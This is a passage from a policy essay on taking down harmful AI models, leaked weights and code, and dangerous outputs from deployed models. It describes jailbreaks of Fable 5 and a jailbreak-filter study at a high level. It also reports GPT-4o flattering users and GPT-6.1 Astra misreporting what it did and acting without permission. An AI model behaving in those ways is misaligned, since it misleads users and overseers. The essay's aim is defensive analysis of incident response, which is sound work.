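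Their study covers models that people openly advertised for harmful purposes on eight libraries up to May 2026. One of the eight is an archive that links to copies held elsewhere. Civitai had already removed 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models listed in the archive, but anyone could still download them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that the original host had deleted 63% of the sexual models that 4chan users shared through an archive in early 2026 at least once. The difference isn't surprising, because people have more reason to share an archive link when the original is gone.

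The archive received a large batch of harmful models on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers. But everything they found on the archive was a copy from another library, so a single bulk import by the archive could explain the jump equally well.

Wang and colleagues classed 935 of the 23,947 harmful models they found as depicting real people, far fewer than the 34,439 such models on Civitai alone in 2024. The two studies used different search methods, and a keyword search would miss a file with a generic name like "Test model". Still, models openly advertised as depicting a real person seem to have become much less common.

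The ban also made celebrity adapters harder to get. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 4chan posts from June to November 2025. One user complained that people now had to make celebrity adapters privately, and that adapters for two particular women couldn't be found anywhere. Others had turned to torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers and leave no host to notify. Guides on the forum linked to torrents of 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities. Discussion of such resources rose briefly in July and August, but the data begin after the ban, so they can't show whether the ban caused the rise. Medeiros and colleagues nevertheless cite Civitai's policy as evidence that hosts can act effectively.

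Celebrities probably gained the most from the removals. Cui and colleagues found that 98.6% of the sexual adapters made for a particular person depicted female celebrities. Yet 55.8% of the 24,105 sexual fakes they identified on 4chan showed people who weren't famous. Newer tools can work from one photograph, without an adapter for that person. Removing every celebrity adapter would not have affected the app that undressed Ruth's school photograph.

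### Reporting a model to Hugging Face

Anyone can report a model through Hugging Face's website or by emailing its safety team. The company then decides whether the model breaks its content policy, which forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found no explicit ban on models of real people, which differs from how Hawkins and colleagues describe it. An uploader could argue that a model of an actress isn't itself sexual content, even if people can use it to make sexual content.

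*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes one model removed that month, which was made to produce sexual pictures of an actress who looked like a teenager in them. The model had been on the site for almost five months. Other models of real people were still up more than a week after 404 Media had reported the general problem. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses, the company removed only some of the models. It left up a video model of the same actress, and the model's description alluded to a film she had made at 15. It also didn't ban the people who had uploaded the most.

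Acting on accounts could achieve more than acting on individual addresses. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. However, some of these accounts store very large collections. Two collections held the same 9,982 files, and the researchers had identified 365 of those as harmful. Deleting both collections would also remove thousands of files that may be harmless.

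The procedure can also remove political material. Hugging Face took down two singing AI models of Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one of them named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a character people use to mock him. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, models of Joe Biden stayed up.

Hugging Face has more control over its "Spaces", apps that people use in a browser, than over models that people can download. Closing a Space that runs on Hugging Face's own computers stops everyone from using it, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after it is deleted. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) tested the models behind prominent image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven of nine did so. In a wider review of popular Spaces, only 3% had code to check the pictures they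 produced.

The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. They collected 1,081 requests in a week, and an AI model classed 73% as sexual. Most of those were attempts to undress or sexualise somebody in the uploaded picture, though Bouchaud and Semenzin couldn't tell how many of these people were real. On July 30, 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

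### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

People can also withdraw the data used to train models. LAION, a German nonprofit, published the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022. It lists the web addresses and captions of more than five billion images, but not the images themselves. Stability AI and its partners used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in a LAION dataset led to suspected child abuse images. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline as the report came out, but it had been public for about 21 months by then.

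LAION took more than eight months to release the cleaned version, which came out on August 30, 2024. It had compared its list with records from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. It urged people who had the old version to switch, but it couldn't delete their copies.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until its publisher, Runway, removed it in August 2024. Other people had copies, and around the start of 2025 Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads of the model a month on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues later found 4,812 harmful models built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion.

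Cleaning the data still matters. Anyone with the old list could use it to find pictures of real children, and Ding and colleagues warn that training on such material enables a model to produce more of it. But they also cite research showing that models can generate child abuse images even after developers filter the training data.

### Judging a file by what it might produce

A model that can produce unlawful pictures usually has lawful uses too. Two of the models Civitai deleted depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media points out that people might want to use them to mock or criticise him. An actor could train an adapter on his own face. Many of the ordinary requests Bouchaud and Semenzin received were for tasks such as removing a background or restoring an old picture, which the same editing models can do.

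Even models considered harmful are used in ordinary software. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used models they had classed as harmful. They identified only 15 projects designed for harmful services, though 240 had too little documentation to classify. Their definition of harm is broad, covering anything that at least one of seven libraries restricts, including models of copyrighted cartoon characters.

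Testing what a model can do doesn't reliably distinguish harmful models from general-purpose ones. Wang and colleagues gave harmful prompts to 170 of the specialised models and to 18 general-purpose models that people had built them from. Another AI model rated the results for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the specialised models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the general-purpose ones. A library that banned every model capable of producing harmful pictures would therefore have to ban many widely used general-purpose models.

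Tests are more useful for apps that a host runs itself, because the host can require a filter instead of removing the app. In August 2026, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make non-consensual intimate images (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026, the project page for the Hugging Face audit).

A moderator can't safely test a model for child abuse images by generating pictures with it, because a successful test would create such an image. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the model's weights and internal behaviour for signs that it was trained on such images, without producing any pictures. The method still needs controlled experiments.

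Hawkins and colleagues suggest that libraries require evidence of consent before hosting an adapter of a real person. This would stop the pupil from openly uploading an adapter of Ruth, and the moderator wouldn't have to guess what people might make with it. It would also block the Putin models unless the library made an exception for political figures. But if the pupil called his file "Test model" and showed no samples, the library might not realise that it depicted anyone.

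## Takedown notices for leaked model weights and code

People upload adapters to Civitai and Hugging Face to share them. Model weights and company code can also leak, which gives the owner a strong reason to send takedown notices. An AI company can recognize its own files and has lawyers to write to hosts, so it avoids most of the trouble that Ruth had. Meta and Anthropic both got GitHub to act on such notices, but neither company regained control of its files.

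### Meta's LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a set of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Researchers had to apply and accept a licence that prohibited commercial use, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan.

The link was a torrent, so Meta had no host to notify. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon available and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

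People also put the model on ordinary hosts, including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub publishes the notices it receives. In one dated March 20, Meta (2023) targeted llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. The sender had looked at some of the repository's forks (linked copies made by other users) and declared that all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub disabled the entire network of 403 repositories.

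By then the model had been circulating for 17 days. The notice removed one convenient way to download it, but the torrents kept working. In June, members of a Senate technology subcommittee wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company was changing its policies in light of LLaMA's "unrestrained availability" (U.S. Senate, 2023). The next month Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the original. Nobody seems to have measured whether the notices slowed the spread in the meantime.

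### Mistral's miqu

In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by enthusiasts, it matched or beat the best model that the French company Mistral had released openly. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

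Mensch also seems to have commented on the Hugging Face page. VentureBeat reports that he didn't demand a takedown and suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution".

Mistral probably lost little by leaving the file up. Mensch described it as an old model, and the leaked version was quantised, meaning that someone had compressed it, which reduced its quality somewhat. The leak also advertised how good Mistral's models were. A copyright claim would have been awkward anyway, because Mistral had made miqu by retraining Meta's Llama 2. These points would not reassure a company whose leaked model could help people break into computer systems.

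Mistral had watermarked the leaked version with a hidden pattern that can help a company identify whose copy was leaked. A watermark may discourage other customers from leaking a model, but it can't recover a model that has already leaked.

### Anthropic's Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked source code for Claude Code, its AI tool for writing software. The version it published that day, 2.1.88, included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace compressed code back to the original. Anyone could use the file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of source code.

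The leak contained code but no model weights. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, explains that the code assembles the instructions and background information that Anthropic's models receive, and turns a user's request into a series of actions. Competitors could copy these techniques, but they couldn't run Claude on their own computers. Outside developers had already worked out parts of the tool, and Anthropic had sent a takedown notice over that too. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that the new information was about the company's plans. The files included 44 features that Anthropic had built but not released, according to theinnovationattorney in *The Claude Source Code Leak*.

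Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a copyright notice against the repository nirholas/claude-code and 96 of its forks. By April 1, GitHub had disabled about 8,100 repositories.

The difference came from how GitHub treats forks. It links a repository and its forks in a network, and disabling one repository used to disable them all. According to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the company began requiring copyright owners to check and list each fork because forks can differ a lot from the original. But GitHub makes an exception if the network has more than 100 repositories and the sender claims that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. Anthropic's notice included that claim, as Meta's had, so GitHub disabled the whole network.

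Many of those repositories had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic has a public Claude Code repository that anyone may fork, and the leaked copy seems to have belonged to the same network of forks. One developer, Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a file of instructions for Claude, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Another developer lost a fork that contained only examples and documentation.

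GitHub sometimes gives a repository's owner about one business day to remove disputed material before it disables anything. That wouldn't have helped here, because Anthropic's lawyer had stated that the entire repository infringed.

Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 forks it had listed, and GitHub could restore the rest. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that the wider removal "was not intentional". His colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

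Anthropic stood by the removal of 97 of the 8,100 repositories that GitHub had disabled, or about 1.2%. Some of the others may have contained leaked code that Anthropic hadn't listed, so the share of mistaken removals may be lower than 98.8%.

GitHub disabled a network of 8,100 repositories, but much of the coverage misread that figure. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* refers to more than 8,100 takedown requests, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats the repositories as copies of the leaked code. A single notice to GitHub often affects many repositories. In 2025, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each, according to GitHub figures that Jenkins cites.

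Anthropic acted much faster than Meta had, but Sigrid Jin, a developer in South Korea, was even faster. Jin used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program overnight in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. About 100,000 people bookmarked it within a day, according to O'Reilly. Claw-Code was still on GitHub at the end of April.

Anthropic's notice covered copies of the original TypeScript files. Claw-Code is a rewrite, and its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's code. To remove it, Anthropic would have had to send another notice arguing that the rewrite itself infringed. Rewriting a large program used to take a team months, which gave the owner of leaked code some protection. With AI, anyone can quickly turn a leaked program into a version the first notice doesn't cover.

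### Copyright and trade secrets in models

GitHub disabled the LLaMA and Claude Code repositories without deciding whether Meta or Anthropic owned a copyright in the contents. The DMCA doesn't require a host to decide that, but the question would matter if an uploader sent a counter-notice or if a host felt confident enough to refuse a takedown notice.

American copyright law protects original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Engineers choose the data, design and settings used to train a model, but no person picks its weights, the billions of numbers that a program adjusts until the model's predictions improve.

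A company could reply that its engineers make creative choices, like an editor who selects poems for an anthology, but the comparison is weak. A reader can see the editor's selection in the anthology, whereas an engineer's choices affect the weights only indirectly and in ways that nobody can predict in detail. The cost of training doesn't help either, because the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that hard work alone does not create a copyright. No American court appears to have ruled on model weights. Meta did not address the problem in its notice, which named LLaMA as the copyrighted work and linked to the blog post announcing it.

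Code is easier to protect by copyright than weights because people have traditionally written it. But Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and the US Copyright Office refuses protection when an AI rather than a person determines "the traditional elements of authorship". Anthropic's rights therefore depend on how closely its engineers directed and revised the code. The engineers probably contributed enough for Anthropic to send a takedown notice for a complete copy, which would include whatever they wrote.

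The claim against Claw-Code is harder to judge. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, so a competitor can write its own program with the same functions. But translating a novel requires the author's permission, and translating a program into another programming language may require it too.

Software companies have traditionally avoided this problem by using two teams. One studies the original and describes what it does, and the other writes new code from the description without seeing the original. An AI that reads the original and then rewrites it combines the two jobs. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, which would normally need Anthropic's permission, but no court has decided the question.

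Trade-secret law fits model weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court can order a thief, or a rival that knowingly uses stolen weights, to stop and pay damages.

Trade-secret law has no equivalent of the DMCA notice, so the owner has to go to court. By its own terms, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is also not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes, so claims under it fall outside the Section 230 exception that exposes hosts to copyright claims. Information also stops being a trade secret once enough people know it. The law is therefore useful against a company that has quietly acquired a stolen model, but much less useful against thousands of people sharing a torrent.

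A company whose weights leak is therefore in much the same position as Ruth was before the Take It Down Act. Copyright offers the fastest procedure, but the company may not own a copyright in the weights.

### Why one copy can be enough

A fake nude of Ruth does more harm each time somebody else sees it, so removing it late still prevents some of the harm. Late removal is less reliable for dangerous weights, because one capable person who has already downloaded them could cause a disaster, even though most people who download them may never do anything harmful. That person can run the model in private and retrain it to remove its safeguards without needing the public copy again.

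For example, suppose one copy of a dangerous model appears online and the number of copies doubles every hour, because everyone who downloads it shares it. After *t* hours there are 2^*t* copies. Suppose one downloader in 10,000 has the skill, equipment and desire to cause a disaster with it. The chance that at least one such person has a copy is then 1 − 0.9999^(2^*t*).

| Hours since the leak | Copies | Public copies left after removing 99% | Chance that a dangerous person already has one |
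|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 or none | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 | 34% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 328 | 96% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 2,621 | almost 100% |

Suppose hosts remove 99% of the public copies after 12 hours, which would be extraordinary by the standards of the Lumen study. The 34% chance that at least one downloader is dangerous doesn't fall, because people still have the file on their own computers. If the 41 remaining public copies keep doubling, there will be 4,096 again in about 6 hours and 40 minutes. By then about 8,150 people will have downloaded the model, and the chance that one of them is dangerous will be 56%. Without the removal, it would have reached 56% after one more hour, so removing 99% of the copies delays that by a little over five and a half hours.

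These numbers are invented, and a real leak could spread more slowly because the files for a large model take a long time to download and few people own the hardware to run one. But someone who badly wants a dangerous model will probably look for it before most people have heard of the leak, so the early risk could be higher than the table shows.

The most important assumption is the share of downloaders who are dangerous. If it is one in a million, the chance that a dangerous downloader has the model after 12 hours is 0.4%, and stopping the spread then would prevent most of the risk. If a hostile intelligence agency is among the first ten to download it, hosts would have to act within about three hours, probably before anyone had sent them a notice.

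Leaked models tend to go out of date quickly, which limits the owner's commercial loss. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, a well-known earlier model, on every task in Meta's tests, but hardly anybody would bother to steal LLaMA today. This is less reassuring if a leaked model can already help someone make a weapon, because newer models don't make the old one any less capable.

### What notices can still achieve

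Taking down leaked weights is more worthwhile when the likely harm comes from many people each doing a little. The senators who wrote to Meta were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. A determined fraudster could find the torrent, but someone who only wanted to try something nasty might give up if the first few links didn't work. Because the harm in such cases depends on the number of users, as it does with pictures, even a late removal helps.

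Notices also make leaked files less convenient to use. PiunikaWeb reported that the leaked Claude Code files became harder to find after GitHub acted, and that developers who rushed to compile the code were running into suspicious software packages. People who get a file from a stranger can't be sure it is safe, and they won't receive the owner's corrections. A business could also face a lawsuit if it openly built a product on leaked weights.

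File-sharing sites try to restore some of this convenience. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers a searchable collection of AI models through links that it claims "can never be taken down". That is an exaggeration, because a torrent stops working when nobody shares the file, and the site still needs a domain and a host. But somebody will probably keep sharing any model that people really want.

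Notices can also backfire, because demanding a file's removal confirms that the file is genuine and draws attention to it. Jenkins attributes the rush to rewrite Claude Code to panic over what Anthropic would do. If Jenkins is right, the threat of a takedown helped produce a version that the takedown couldn't reach. A company should still send notices against weights that could help people commit serious crimes, but it should check the list of forks first and assume that copies will survive.

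### Before and after a leak

Because removal works so poorly, most protection has to come before a leak. Mistral's model leaked through a customer's employee, and Anthropic's code leaked because somebody missed a manual step when preparing a release. In response, Anthropic automated more of its release process and added checks. Companies can also keep fewer copies of their weights and limit who can access them.

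A large model's size can give security staff time to notice a theft. If the weights take up one terabyte and a company's servers can send out only 50 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 20 days to copy them.

Keeping the weights on the company's own servers also makes mistakes easier to correct. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that users got into the model in April 2026 by guessing where it was located online. Despite the word "leaked" in the title, they appear to have gained access without copying the weights. A company can cut off that kind of access at any time.

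The most recent reported theft involved Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the models included partly trained weights. On October 24, intruders reached some of the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained more customer data.

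There is no sign that the thieves have published any of the models. Investigators linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, and 林 connects the incident to a trade in illicit access to AI systems. If such a group sells stolen weights privately, there may never be a public copy for a takedown notice to target.

Fireworks began warning customers the day after it discovered the first breach. It also replaced stolen credentials, isolated the affected systems, hired outside investigators and informed the police. One customer, the software company Notion, then published a notice for its own users (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

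However, Fireworks initially told customers that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. It corrected that statement on November 9, more than a month after the discovery. A customer who relied on the first statement would have lost that time to respond. After a theft, a company should warn people about everything the thieves could have reached, even if it hasn't yet confirmed what they took.

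If the stolen model is dangerous, the warning has to reach people beyond the company's customers, and the right defence depends on what the model can do. A bank that learns of a leaked voice-cloning model can stop accepting voices as proof of identity. If the model is good at finding security flaws, its owner can use the original to search widely used software for them and tell the developers, so they can fix the flaws before the thieves attack.

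## Responding quickly to dangerous outputs from a deployed model

A developer can change or switch off a model on its own servers for every user at once, whereas it can't recall leaked weights. But it first has to learn that something is wrong, and people are much less likely to report a dangerous answer from a chatbot than a dangerous picture.

### Why ordinary notices fit badly

Ruth could send the social network a link to her picture, but a dangerous answer from a model usually has no public link because it appears in a private conversation. Deleting the answer achieves little, since the user has already read it and can ask again. Another user may get the same information in different words, which a fingerprint of the first answer would not match.

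Often nobody who sees a harmful output has a reason to complain. If a chatbot helps a man plan a poisoning, only he sees the answer, and he wanted it. Warnings therefore come mostly from outside testers, users who run into the same fault by accident, and the developer's own monitoring. Monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.

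A report of a dangerous output can itself be dangerous. Ruth's notice contained a web address, but a convincing report about a weapons recipe may contain the recipe. If a model has produced child abuse images, even possessing the evidence may be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave any guidance on such material.

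### What a developer can do to a live model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes the ways a developer can restrict a model after release. The narrowest is to suspend particular accounts. Anthropic suspended researchers whose work might have involved bioweapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Suspensions work when a few people cause the trouble, but they don't help much once a jailbreak is public.

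A filter blocks certain requests or answers and leaves the account open. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems to check conversations as they happen. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still finds nothing dangerous. As a result, honest programmers get more refusals.

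The developer can also restrict a feature, for example by stopping the model from browsing the web or limiting the number of prompts per hour. A limit on prompts helps against mass disinformation, where the harm depends on volume, but not against a single weapons recipe.

Going back to an earlier version of the model undoes a bad update without cutting off users' access, but it can't fix a flaw that the earlier version shares.

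Withdrawing the model stops all use of it, both harmful and useful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few businesses could have come to depend on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to withdraw models as hospitals, power companies and others build on them. The cost of a mistaken removal, *C* in the removal model set out earlier, is a few dollars for a picture but could be enormous for a widely used AI model.

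They suggest preparing for this by stating in contracts that access may be restricted, arranging substitutes for customers who can't go without the model, and keeping a list of vetted users who would retain access. They also worry that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution will lose customers to a less careful rival.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions.

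OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and it says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users had it by Tuesday, April 29, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

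The stopgap therefore came within a day of the decision, but about three days after the first users received the update. As with Ruth's picture, much of the delay came before anyone decided to act.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Before the launch, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused the problem, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases.

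In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). This is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

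At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Accounts differ on what led to the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, attributes it to Anthropic's failure to fix the flaw immediately and disable access. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic says that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Semafor reported that the motive was different, a fear that a group linked to China had gained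 access.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which was defending itself, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. The order didn't apply to OpenAI, whose models had shown comparable abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

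The withdrawal did deprive defenders of useful models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter in which technology leaders complained that security teams had lost the best models for finding and fixing flaws.

Matt O'Brien reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies on June 26. This limited access resembles the list of vetted users in *Deployment Corrections*, and it would have done more good on June 12, when the suspension began. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the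 filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### Blocking a class of misuse from a few examples

A filter that stops only the exact prompt in a report would be as easy to evade as an exact fingerprint. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer can also block variations of a reported prompt. For each of six jailbreaking methods, they gave each defence as few as one successful example. Another AI model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per method, and the researchers trained a filter on these variations and on harmless requests.

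Averaged over three models, the trained filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for fresh attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions that imitated attackers adapting. Without the variations, about 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them.

The filter refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. That result slightly overstates its performance, because the researchers trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection. The attackers in the experiment also didn't know how the defence worked, and real ones might design attacks around it. Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5 is comparable only to the result for familiar attacks, because it concerns the specific technique that Amazon reported.

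Peng and colleagues assume that the developer notices a successful attack after the answer has gone out. This is acceptable if an attacker needs the model's help for weeks, because the developer can step in before much harm is done. The defence comes too late if a single answer can do great harm.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a monitor that reads a model's internal activity to catch misuse as it happens. The monitor flagged about 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. It improved when the researchers gave it more labelled examples, so each confirmed report could help too.

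Even a false positive rate of 0.56% produces many false alarms on a popular service. Suppose a model handles a million coding sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and a monitor catches 90 of those. It will also flag about 5,600 harmless sessions, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct. A developer could reasonably pause the flagged sessions or send them to a weaker model, but it shouldn't suspend the accounts without a closer look.

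### What companies must report to governments

Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI companies to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act applies this requirement to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Can the government order a fix? |
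|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable public authority such as the police | No |
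| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |

The code gives a company two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not complying. The two states can seek penalties from a company that fails to report, but neither state's law lets officials recall a model.

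These duties mostly begin once something has gone badly wrong. They would usually not cover a jailbreak that a tester has found but nobody has used, or most of what GPT-4o told its users. California lets the public report incidents to the state, but none of the three laws gives an ordinary user a right to have the developer fix a dangerous model within a set time.

The US government had no law for recalling Fable 5 either, which may be why it used export controls, which are designed to keep technology from foreigners. An executive order that President Trump signed earlier that month lets officials vet new models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer volunteers. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

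### A workable procedure

A better procedure would borrow from notice and takedown but act on the model instead of one answer. Anyone should be able to report a problem, since most of the complaints about GPT-4o came from ordinary users, while Fable 5 shows the value of expert testers. An open form will attract unusable reports, like the 838 that one firm sent to Automattic. Developers could handle reports from testers with a good record first, as platforms do with trusted flaggers in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

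People need a confidential way to report dangerous outputs. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared let people stay anonymous, and the number of questions ranged from seven to 53. Their own system, FLARE-AI, requires only six answers. It checks at the start whether the case involves child abuse material and, if so, directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. For reports about weapons or hacking, the first message should describe the problem without the dangerous details, which a small team can then collect securely. A collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by keeping no central copy of reports, but each developer still has to protect the ones it receives.

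#### Severity and deadlines

The developer then has to decide how serious the problem is. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale has five levels, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

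Those criteria measure help to attackers, so GPT-4o would have scored close to zero although it affected a huge number of people. A general scale should also count how many users a fault reaches and how badly it can hurt them. The deadlines could look like this:

| Severity | Example | Time to assess the report | Time to restrict the model after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Attackers are using a flaw to threaten lives or essential services | 1 hour | 4 hours |
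| High | A flaw gives dangerous help that other tools don't, or an update harms many users | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Moderate | A narrow flaw gives limited help that is hard to get elsewhere | 3 days | 7 days |
| Low | Other public tools give the same help | 14 days | No restriction needed |

These times are strict but realistic. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it decided to act and restored the old version in about a day. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A lasting repair takes longer, though the new filter for Fable 5 was ready in less than three weeks.

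Developers grade the flaws in their own models, which is the weak point of this process. Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for several developers, complains that the companies dispute the severity of findings, choose their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on them (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 flaw was low in severity, but the government treated it as critical.

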